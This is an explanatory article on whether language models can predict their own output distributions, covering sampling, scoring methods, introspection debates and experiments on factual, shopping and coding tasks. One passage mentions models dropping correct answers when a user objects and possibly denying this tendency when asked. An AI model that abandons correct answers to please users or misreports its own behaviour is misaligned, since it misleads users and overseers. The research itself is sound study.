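# Whether language models can predict their own output distributions

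## What an output distribution is and why a model might need to know its own

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots and other services built on such models usually pick the continuation partly at random, so asking the same model the same question a hundred times may produce several different answers, some more often than others. The frequencies of these answers make up the model's output distribution. An outsider can measure them by repeating the question, but it is less clear whether the model could predict them without those runs, or whether a model trying to choose at random with set probabilities could predict that its choices will not match those probabilities.

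### From prompt to token

Models read and write in tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, follow a single step of the process. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers and compares that list with a learned list for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields one raw score, a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a further function, softmax, converts them into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$, and a setting $T$ that engineers call the temperature, the probability is

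$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal's toy example is a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens, each naming an action, and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax gives these probabilities at three temperatures:

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
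| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The logits are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and software that accepts a temperature of zero usually just picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperatures above zero, a sampler lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose interval contains that number.

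Given the same weights, text and numerical conditions, the network produces the same logits every time. (On a hosted service, the numerical conditions vary slightly, for instance with the other requests that the machine processes in the same batch.) Randomness enters afterwards, when a token is sampled. This already complicates self-prediction, because the temperature is applied outside the network and the prompt may not mention it.

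Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove tokens before the sampler draws one. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases the sampler sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to one. With a top-p of 0.8 in the table above, the first two tokens at temperature 1 together reach 0.839, so the sampler chooses between them with probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24. At 0.5 it keeps only the first token and always picks it, while at 2.0 it keeps three. Top-k would keep the same tokens at all three temperatures, since temperature never changes their order. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that the result of top-p depends on whether the software applies temperature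 before or after truncation.

Truncation can remove an option entirely. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is" after the words "My name". A top-p of 0.95 then removes every other continuation, including the valid "was". Similarly, a model that should pick an option 4% of the time could have exactly the right token probabilities and still never pick it. Greedy decoding has an even stronger effect. In an example from *Heads or Tails* (2025), a model that gives "Heads" only a slightly higher probability than "Tails" writes "Heads" every time.

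### From tokens to answers

Most people who ask a model a question care about the answer and not much about the wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 or "London" with 0.1. The model looks quite uncertain if each string is counted separately, but the first two replies mean the same thing, so the probability that it answers Paris is 0.9.

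Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write the general rule as a sum. Let $\varphi$ be a function that maps each string $w$ to the answer it expresses. The probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{w:\,\varphi(w)=a} P(w \mid x)$$

and each $P(w \mid x)$ is itself a product of token probabilities, one for each token in the string. Even a coin toss needs this bookkeeping. In the models of *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), "heads" is a single token but "tails" takes two, so the probability of "tails" is a product of two numbers. That paper then rescales the results so that heads and tails sum to one. The step is convenient, though it hides how often the model would have written something else entirely, such as a refusal to toss a coin. Wagner and Abend keep a separate category for invalid replies.

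Reasoning pulls the two distributions further apart. Many current models write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer, and the sampler draws every token of that text as well. With $z$ for the chain of reasoning,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives this formula and notes that the result differs from the probability of the same answer when the model skips the thinking. Nobody can compute the full sum because there are too many possible sequences. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Researchers therefore estimate the answer distribution by running the model many times.

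Suppose that half of a model's chains of reasoning on "toss a coin" settle on heads and half on tails, and that the model then writes the word it settled on with probability 0.99. Every run ends with a near-certain token, even though the answers split evenly across runs. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, give this as a reason to count answers instead of reading off token probabilities, because after a chain of reasoning those probabilities are conditional on that particular chain.

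The probabilities of different answers can also shift as a model reasons. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) stops a chain of reasoning at successive points, samples many independent continuations from each point, and records their final answers. In one example, 12 is the most common answer at first, but 18 later overtakes it. If a model has to predict its answer before it reasons, the leading answer at that point may therefore not be the one it finally gives.

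### Believing that a coin is fair

A model can correctly state that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still write "heads" in nine runs out of ten. Its belief about an event in the world need not match its own behaviour.

A model's output probabilities should sometimes differ from the probabilities of the events it describes. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that favours heads. If someone asks a model to predict an unseen toss, and only accuracy counts, the model should write "heads" every time, however slight the coin's bias. If someone asks for the chance of heads, it should report that probability. A model that merely continues text about a coin toss will follow what people tend to write, which has its own biases. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is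 yellow.

So the mismatch is not in itself a fault, but it becomes one when a user asks for outputs at a particular frequency, such as fair coin flips. Xiao and colleagues found that on such tasks, models that describe the distribution accurately do not sample from it faithfully.

### Intended, predicted and executed

Suppose a model has to call heads or tails in a game, with instructions to say "heads" with probability 0.7 and "tails" with probability 0.3. These probabilities are its intended distribution, which it could also have worked out in its own reasoning. Someone then asks how often it would say "heads" over many runs of the same prompt, and it replies 75%, so its predicted distribution is 0.75 to 0.25. When someone runs the prompt a thousand times with fixed sampler settings, the model says "heads" 940 times, so its executed distribution is about 0.94 to 0.06.

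The execution gap, the difference between intended and executed, is 24 percentage points. The prediction error, the difference between predicted and executed, is 19. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If it had predicted 94%, its prediction error would have been zero, but the execution gap would still have been 24 points. If it had repeated the 70% from its instructions, its prediction would have been correct only if it had also followed those instructions correctly, and even a correct prediction of this kind would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

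The executed distribution depends on both the prompt and the sampler. Lowering the temperature might raise the 0.94 to 1 without changing the intention or the prediction. The probability that the coin itself lands heads is a separate number that isn't used to calculate either error.

### Why an agent would want to randomise

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions instead of picking one action for certain. The usual reason to use one is that an opponent can exploit predictable choices. For example, a goalkeeper will soon learn to stop a penalty taker who always shoots left. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a single agent that remembers everything it has seen and done never does strictly better by randomising, but an agent that forgets might need to randomise.

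The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads into a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. He knows he is absent-minded and that, when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell which exit it is. A plan that names a single action can never get him home, because always leaving takes him off at the first exit and always continuing takes him to the motel.

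Now let him continue with probability $q$ at each junction, with a fresh draw each time. He leaves at the first exit with probability $1-q$, at the second with probability $q(1-q)$, and never with probability $q^2$. His expected payoff is

$$E(q) = 0\cdot(1-q) + 4\,q(1-q) + 1\cdot q^2 = 4q - 3q^2$$

The slope, $4 - 6q$, is zero at $q = 2/3$, where the payoff is $8/3 - 4/3 = 4/3$. Flipping a fair coin at each junction does nearly as well, with a payoff of 1.25.

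Randomizing helps the driver only if he makes a new draw at each junction. If he instead tossed a coin once, in the bar, to choose between "always leave" and "always continue", his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1 and could not exceed 1. Piccione and Rubinstein reserve the name "mixed strategy" for that single toss and call the plan with a new draw at each junction a "behavioral strategy", though both are mixed strategies in the looser sense of a plan that assigns probabilities to actions.

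Suppose next that an agent in the driver's place intends 2/3 and actually continues with some other probability $r$. Its payoff is $4r - 3r^2$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{4}{3} - 3\left(r - \frac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

The loss in expected payoff grows with the square of the gap between the agent's actual probability of continuing and the intended 2/3. Continuing three times in four lowers the payoff by only about 0.02, but always continuing lowers it to 1, the same as if the agent had never considered randomising. Such an agent is realistic, since reasoning models told to follow unequal probabilities in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) chose the likelier action almost every time.

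This agent will also misjudge where it is. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that a driver at a junction should set his probability of being at the first one equal to the fraction of his junction visits, over many trips, that are to the first. He reaches the first on every trip and the second on a fraction $q$ of trips, so this probability is $1/(1+q)$. It is 0.6 for a driver who continues two times in three and 0.5 for one who always continues. An agent that mistakes its intention for its behaviour therefore miscalculates both the value of its plan and the probability that it is at the first junction.

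Researchers disagree about what the driver should do with that belief. Piccione and Rubinstein calculated that a driver who reconsiders at a junction with a belief of 0.6 would prefer to continue only one time in three, and they called the conflict with the original plan a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but that no inconsistency follows. The plan made in the bar has the same payoff on either view.

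Separate runs of one model on the same prompt are in a similar position to the driver at his two junctions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models copies of an agent this way, with no copy knowing what another has seen or done. So if the runs are to split two to one between two actions, each run has to choose at random with those odds, independently of the others.

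## How a self-prediction is asked for and scored

The 75% forecast in the coin example above came from one direct question. Researchers have used several other kinds of question, and the answers don't all measure the same thing.

### Forms of question

The most direct way to get a self-prediction is to ask for a percentage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) describe a kind of situation to a model and ask in how many of 100 such situations it would take a certain action. The model must reply with a whole number from 0 to 100. This number is easy to compare with a measured rate, but it covers only one option. If a model predicts that it would pick blue 30% of the time, the other 70% could all be red or be spread over ten colours. The answer may also depend on how bad the action looks. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would drop a correct answer because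 a user objected, most replies were close to 0%, which could reflect either ignorance or denial.

The phrase "situations like this" also matters. Blandfort and Pawar's rate for dropping correct answers covers up to 20 different exam questions on one subject. A model that always drops its correct answer on the same half of them has a rate of 50%, even though its answer to any single prompt never varies. Getting closer to a predicted distribution in the sense used here requires showing the model the exact prompt and asking for the probability of each answer. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a version of this, with one question at a time.

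A model can cover every option at once by writing a full list of probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models write lists such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%" to estimate how groups of people would answer survey questions. Such a list may describe something other than the model's own behaviour. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. The model wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution, but answered A every time when asked to draw from it in 200 separate calls. Its list matched the target exactly, but as a self-prediction it would have been off by 30 percentage points. Anyone asking for a self-prediction therefore has to specify that they mean the model's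 own answers over repeated runs.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used hypothetical questions. Each began with "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a prompt, and then asked about a property of the model's reply, such as what its second character would be. They didn't ask for the reply itself because the model could then ignore the preface and just answer the prompt. They also didn't let the model reason in writing first, because it could then write out the reply and read off the second character instead of predicting it.

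A single hypothetical question yields one guess, not a percentage, so Binder and colleagues asked each question 20 times at temperature 1 and counted the guesses. In their illustration, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its answer, a perfect self-predictor would guess "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. It could do this by self-simulation, internally running the computation that produces the animal, without being able to state the 70% figure. Because "cat" and "bat" share a second letter, the test cannot show whether the model predicts their relative frequencies correctly.

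Open-ended questions have no fixed options to list, so Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked models for a written summary of the possible answers. Their example of a good summary names Paris as the main city of France with 75% confidence and adds that "it could also be Toulouse or Marseille". A summary can include answers the researcher never thought of and details a table would leave out. It is harder to score, because the scorer has to judge how well a paragraph matches a set of sampled answers. Kirchhof and colleagues built a score for this that uses a second model as the judge.

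Finally, a forced choice asks for no numbers, so the model doesn't have to state how often it would behave badly. Blandfort and Pawar show a model two situations and ask in which it would be more likely to take the action. Many such comparisons produce a ranking but not the rates themselves, so a model could rank every situation correctly and still be wrong about whether the rates are near 5% or near 80%. Models may favour whichever option comes first, so Blandfort and Pawar swap the order in half of the runs.

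### Finding the true frequencies

The general method is to run the prompt many times and count the answers. Each run needs a fresh context, because a model that can see its earlier answers may balance them. Thirty letters written in one reply, which Meister and colleagues also collected, are therefore not equivalent to 30 runs. The sampler settings must match those the forecast is about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under study.

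If the answer is a single token and no reasoning comes before it, anyone with access to the network's output probabilities can read the probability of each possible answer directly, with no sampling error. These probabilities still need adjusting for temperature and truncation, as described above.

The answers on a researcher's list may not be the ones the model would write. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that an untrained model gave the listed answers a total probability near zero. The usual distance measure, applied only to the listed answers, is then about 0.5, which looks like a middling score even though the mismatch is almost complete. A second experiment in the paper used 100 generated answers per question, grouped into clusters.

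Reading the final token's probabilities from a single run doesn't work for models that reason before they answer, because those probabilities depend on the particular chain of reasoning, and skipping the reasoning changes the distribution. Averaging the probabilities over many chains would give the right result but still requires repeated runs. Blandfort and Pawar count sampled decisions in their test of demographic bias so that they can include reasoning models.

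### Measuring the error

Let $p(a)$ be the executed probability of answer $a$ and $q(a)$ the predicted one. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, describe total variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. When there are only two answers, it equals the error in the probability of either one.

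The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from executed to predicted is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

in units called nats. It measures how much more surprising the answers are, on average, to someone who expects $q$ than to someone who knows $p$. KL penalises false certainty far more heavily than total variation does. If a model predicts 0% for an answer that then turns up once, the divergence is infinite, so a test that asks for whole percentages needs some rule for zeros.

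Other measures compare one rate across many conditions, such as subjects or prompts. With $\hat y_i$ for the predicted and $y_i$ for the measured rate in condition $i$, the mean absolute error over $C$ conditions is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

and leaving out the absolute value gives the signed bias, which is negative if the model tends to predict too low. The Pearson correlation is

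$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where bars mark averages. It measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates, regardless of their level.

Predictions can do well on correlation and badly on absolute error, or the reverse. Suppose the measured rates in three conditions are 10%, 20% and 30%. A model that predicts 60%, 70% and 80% has a perfect correlation of 1 but a mean absolute error of 50 points. A model that predicts 20% each time is off by less than 7 points on average, but its correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar, whose main measure is correlation, score such constant predictions as zero. To correct its own odds, an agent needs predictions that are close to the measured rates, not just highly correlated with them.

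### How much of the error is chance

Suppose a model predicts that it will split 50/50 between two answers, and it gives one of them in 63 of 100 runs. The total variation distance is 0.13. The KL divergence is

$$0.63\,\ln\frac{0.63}{0.5} + 0.37\,\ln\frac{0.37}{0.5} \approx 0.034 \text{ nats}$$

However, 63% is an estimate of the executed probability. Miller gives the standard error of such a proportion as $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37/100} \approx 0.048$, and the 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 53% to 73%. The interval excludes the predicted 50%, so the prediction was probably wrong, but the error could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side would take about 1,000 runs.

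This formula fails when a model nearly always gives the same answer. After 100 identical answers in 100 runs, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point, as if a different answer were impossible. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For 100 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%. For 63 out of 100, it runs from 53% to 72%, which is nearly the same as the interval from the formula above.

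Even a perfect predictor will seem to make errors. If $X$ is the number of heads in $N$ tosses, each with probability $p$ of heads, the average distance of $X$ from its expected value is

$$E|X - Np| = 2\nu(1-p)\binom{N}{\nu}p^{\nu}(1-p)^{N-\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is $Np$ rounded up. The formula is De Moivre's, as *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift* (2026) notes. For a fair coin and 100 tosses, it gives 3.98 heads. A model that correctly predicts 50% will therefore miss the observed frequency by about 4 points on average. With 20 runs, the number that Binder and colleagues took per prompt, the average miss is 8.8 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.3. Testing more prompts does not bring this average down, because absolute errors cannot cancel each other out.

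Arabi and colleagues correct for sampling noise by estimating the distance that a perfect sampler would show after the same number of draws and reporting only the excess. In the example, this would be 0.13 minus 0.04, or 0.09. The correction is useful for comparing tasks, since distributions with more possible answers produce more noise. But it is exact only if the true error is zero. If the model's real frequency is 63%, chance makes the observed error too small about as often as too large, so the uncorrected 0.13 is the better estimate.

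Running each prompt many times does not make up for having few prompts. Running 20 prompts 50 times each produces 1,000 answers, but as Miller points out, answers to the same question are not independent data points about the model's performance in general. The error bar on the average score should therefore come from the variation between the 20 prompts.

### What a good score has to beat

If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each self-prediction score with the score for always guessing the most common answer to that type of question, and treat any score that is no better as a failure. For full distributions, a natural equivalent is to give every option the same probability. On Meister and colleagues' survey questions, this uniform guess had an average total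 variation distance of 0.36, which was harder to beat than the 0.71 from putting all the probability on the correct top answer.

Cross-prediction tests whether a model is predicting itself with knowledge that any outsider could have. Binder and colleagues train two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then ask both to predict how the first will behave on new tasks. They then swap the roles. If each model predicts itself better than the other model does, a general difference in ability can't explain the result.

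A self-advantage in both directions still isn't conclusive evidence of self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that it could come from differences between the models' training data or built-in tendencies. Suppose one model often outputs the number 7 and predicts 7 for every model, while another does the same with 3. Each will predict itself better than it predicts the other, even without self-knowledge. Training on the other model's behaviour should reduce this effect, but may not remove it.

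Blandfort and Pawar use a comparison that needs no training. They replace "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general" and leave the rest of the information unchanged. In their tests, answers to the general question predicted the model's behaviour equally well, so asking about "you" added nothing. They also compare a model's predictions with the average measured behaviour of other models, which can be calculated without asking the model anything. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add a control for tests in which a model predicts labels derived from its own internal activity. They train a simple classifier that is given only the input. If the classifier does as well as the model, the task did not require access to the model's internal state.

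Comparisons between two predictors work best when the researcher tests both on the same prompts and analyses the differences prompt by prompt. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 4 points by Miller's formula, compared with 5.7 if the predictors were tested on unrelated sets of prompts.

Measurement noise limits how high a self-prediction score can get. Blandfort and Pawar call the highest achievable correlation the noise ceiling. To estimate it, they simulate pairs of repeat measurements using the measured rate and number of samples in each condition, then calculate how strongly the paired measurements correlate. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, because both simulated measurements are noisy, whereas a perfect prediction has no noise and is compared with a single noisy measurement.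 If repeat measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a self-prediction correlation of 0.4 is half the maximum. They exclude cases in which repeat measurements correlate at less than 0.5.

The ceiling also helps interpret a poor score. If the average behaviour of other models correlates with a model's measured rates at $r_{\text{pool}}$, and the ceiling is $c$, then $1-(r_{\text{pool}}/c)^2$ estimates how much of the reliable variation is specific to that model. For accuracy on exam questions, this share was only about 0.04, because models largely do worse on the same subjects. A model that fails to show self-knowledge on that test therefore had very little behaviour specific to itself to predict.

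### Whether the model needs privileged access

A model can predict its own outputs accurately without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it was trained to, without inspecting its internal state. The paper calls such reports accurate but ungrounded.

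Researchers disagree about what else a self-report needs to count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), require only a causal connection between the internal state and the report. Their main example is a model that writes a sentence and then infers from it whether its temperature is high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), reply that this requirement is too weak. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report whether they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection.

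Song and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. "Privileged access" refers to this advantage. They argue on practical grounds that if a model judges its temperature from its own text, its self-report provides nothing an external evaluator couldn't get, because another model can read the same text and make the same judgment.

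The condition about compute matters for output distributions because an outsider can always estimate them by running the model. After 100 runs, the outsider's estimate will typically be within about 4 percentage points of the true frequency, so a self-prediction is only interesting if it takes much less compute than that. With the compute for a single reply, the outsider gets only one run, which gives little information about frequencies. A stronger baseline is a second model that already has information about how language models tend to behave, since its forecast also takes one reply.

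Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. They also require the model to represent something about its own internal states, as well as use them. A model that predicts its answer by simulating itself could have privileged access and still fail this requirement, because it would only be running its ordinary computation again.

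These requirements matter little to someone who only wants an accurate number. A person who reads their temperature off a thermometer still knows whether to take medicine. An agent about to call heads or tails usually can't stop to have an evaluator run it 100 times, but it may have learned from its training data that language models say "heads" too often. If a forecast based on this is correct for the agent's own prompt and sampler settings, it is as useful for adjusting the odds as one obtained by introspection. Such a forecast is more likely to fail where the model differs from other models, so its accuracy needs checking on those cases in particular.

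## How accurately models describe their own spread of answers

In the simplest test of self-prediction, researchers ask an unmodified model what answers it would give, then compare its reply with a large sample of its actual answers. They have run versions of this test on factual questions, shopping choices, pieces of code and moral dilemmas.

### Factual questions

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, asked 20 models for written summaries of their possible answers, of the "it could also be Toulouse" kind described above. To score such a summary, they start from a definition of an ideal one. A reader of the ideal summary could predict the model's next answer exactly as well as a reader of many sampled answers. If $A^{(1:N)}$ stands for $N$ sampled answers, $S$ for the summary and $B$ for one further answer, the condition is

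$$I(A^{(1:N)};B) = I(S;B)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Nobody can calculate these quantities directly for free text, so Kirchhof and colleagues use a fill-in-the-blank test instead:

1. They sample 50 answers from the model.
2. They sample a further answer at temperature 1 and blank out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
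3. A judge model, Qwen2.5 7B, reads the question and the summary, and gives a probability for each word that could fill the blank.
4. The judge does the same again with the 50 sampled answers in place of the summary.
5. The score is the distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities, averaged over the words of 50 further answers (leaving out very common words) and over all the questions.

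In the paper's example, the judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the samples. The score is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, and lower is better. It measures how much probability must move between words to turn one set into the other, weighted by how far apart the words are. If all words are treated as one unit apart, it equals the total variation distance, which here is about 0.1.

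A score like this is only useful here if it penalises wrong frequencies as well as missing answers, and it mostly does. Kirchhof and colleagues compared a summary that gave correct percentages with one that joined the same answers with "or", and the summary with percentages scored better in 80% of cases. A complete summary scored better than one that left out some answers or details in 93% of cases. On multiple-choice questions, they also compared the percentages in a summary directly with the real ones. This direct comparison agreed only moderately with the score on single questions, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but the two measures ranked the methods identically when averaged over the whole dataset.

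The main experiment used 1,000 questions from each of three collections of factual questions, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each model wrote one summary straight away and another after reasoning about the possible answers. For comparison, Kirchhof and colleagues also scored the model's greedy answer, with no mention of any alternative, and summaries that the model wrote after reading 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The scores for three of the larger models, multiplied by 1,000, were:

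| Model | Greedy answer only | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

All three models did worse when they described their answers than when they gave a single answer, and reasoning made the descriptions even worse. The four models trained to reason show the same pattern. Qwen3 32B, for instance, scored 93 with its greedy answer, 96 with a reasoned summary and 85 with a summary of 20 samples, where lower is better. A few smaller models are exceptions, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose reasoned summaries beat its greedy answers by 2 points.

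The good results with samples show that the models can adequately summarise answers they are given. On one set of questions, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers scored 90, and the model scored 88. Without the samples, the model lacks the information about which answers it would give.

The greedy answer is a harder baseline to beat than it seems, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on 50% of the questions and Gemma 3 27B did so on 71%. For those questions, a single answer is the best possible summary, and adding any alternative makes the score worse. To predict its own answers well, a model would therefore have to predict which questions it always answers the same way.

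Qwen2.5 72B mostly doesn't know this. Kirchhof and colleagues had another model sort its answers and its reasoned summaries by whether they contained one answer or several:

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers agree | 18% | 36% |
| Sampled answers differ | 7% | 39% |

The more common error, on 36% of questions, was to list alternatives that the model never gave in practice. On another 7%, the summary gave only one answer although the samples differed. Samples differed on 46% of questions, and the summary listed several answers in 85% of those cases. But it also did so in 67% of the cases where the samples agreed, so a summary that lists several answers is only weak evidence that the model's answers would vary.

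The alternatives were still somewhat useful. On Natural Questions, 74% of the reasoned summaries included the true answer, compared with 71% of the greedy answers. This suggests that the model was listing answers that might be correct, including some it would rarely give. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for all possible answer options, which can be read as a question about the world. The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating such summaries as self-predictions, but weaker evidence about what a model would reply if asked how often it would answer "Paris". All 20 models are also open models from 2024 and 2025, far behind the best current systems.

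### Shopping choices

In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o play a shopper who could buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents each and set Pampers at 16 different prices. At each price, they ran the prompt 1,000 times at temperature 1 and counted the choices. They then changed the prompt to ask for the probability of buying each option, as a percentage, and ran it another 1,000 times per price.

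GPT-4o's stated probability of buying Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price, but its actual choices depended heavily on price. In the standard choice model that Sun and Zhang fitted to the counts, GPT-4o would pick Pampers about 93% of the time if both brands cost the same, and each extra cent on the price of Pampers would cut the odds by more than a third. The stated probability is therefore more than 40 percentage points too low at equal prices. It is nearly right at a price of around 36 cents, but only because the fitted share happens to fall to about half there.

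The correct frequencies were nevertheless present in the network's output. Sun and Zhang find the first token in each reply that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token, and read the probabilities that the network gave to the alternatives at that position. If $P_\tau(j)$ is the probability of option $j$ at pivot position $\tau$, what they call the "model belief" is

$$b(j) = \frac{P_\tau(j)}{\sum_{j'} P_\tau(j')}$$

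where the sum runs over the available options. The value differs between runs because the text before the pivot differs, but its average over many runs equals the frequency of choice $j$. (This holds when the sampler uses the network's probabilities unchanged, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation.) Each run then yields a probability where counting yields only a single choice, and Sun and Zhang needed up to 20 times fewer runs to estimate the effect of price accurately.

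Someone who could read GPT-4o's token probabilities would get a good estimate of its spread of answers from a handful of runs, while the model's own statements would still be misleading after a thousand. Evidently, a model may have accurate probabilities when it chooses an answer but be unable to report them when asked.

Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The prompt casts the model as a shopper and asks how likely "you" are to buy each option, so GPT-4o may have described a plausible customer instead of its own replies over repeated runs. The actual frequencies also depend on the reply format. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, the choices switched from one brand to the other more abruptly as the price rose. A forecast that is right for free-form replies would therefore be wrong for one-word replies, and the question about percentages doesn't specify a format.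 Neither feature explains why the stated probability barely changes with price, because an ordinary shopper would also care about price, and GPT-4o's choices respond to it in both formats.

### Code and other checkable features

In a newer benchmark from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) show a model a prompt and ask for the probability that its reply would have a certain feature if it responded "multiple times with resampling". A program can usually check for the feature, such as whether a piece of code contains a loop or whether an answer is longer than 200 words. They also tell the model to consider its own tendencies rather than what the correct answer should be.

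In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was given a short programming task about nested brackets and asked whether its code would call any of Python's common built-in functions. The model gave a probability of 0.92, reasoning that `max()` was the standard way to track the greatest depth and that a plain comparison would also work but was unusual. In five actual attempts, it used the plain comparison four times and `max()` once. Five runs is a small sample, but the Wilson interval for one in five is about 4% to 62%, all below the predicted 92%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it is not evidence of how common such failures are.

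Their averages are more informative, but need careful reading. For a forecast $r$ and a measured rate $g$, the score is

$$1 - (r-g)^2$$

which gives Opus 4.7 about 0.48 in the example. Across six models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average score on this task was 0.767. That sounds respectable, but a forecaster who always replied "50%" could never score below 0.75, because no rate is more than 50 points away from it. The models did little better than that guaranteed minimum. Rewording the question hardly changed the result, with averages between 0.767 and 0.770 for all four versions, so an unlucky phrasing is probably not to blame.

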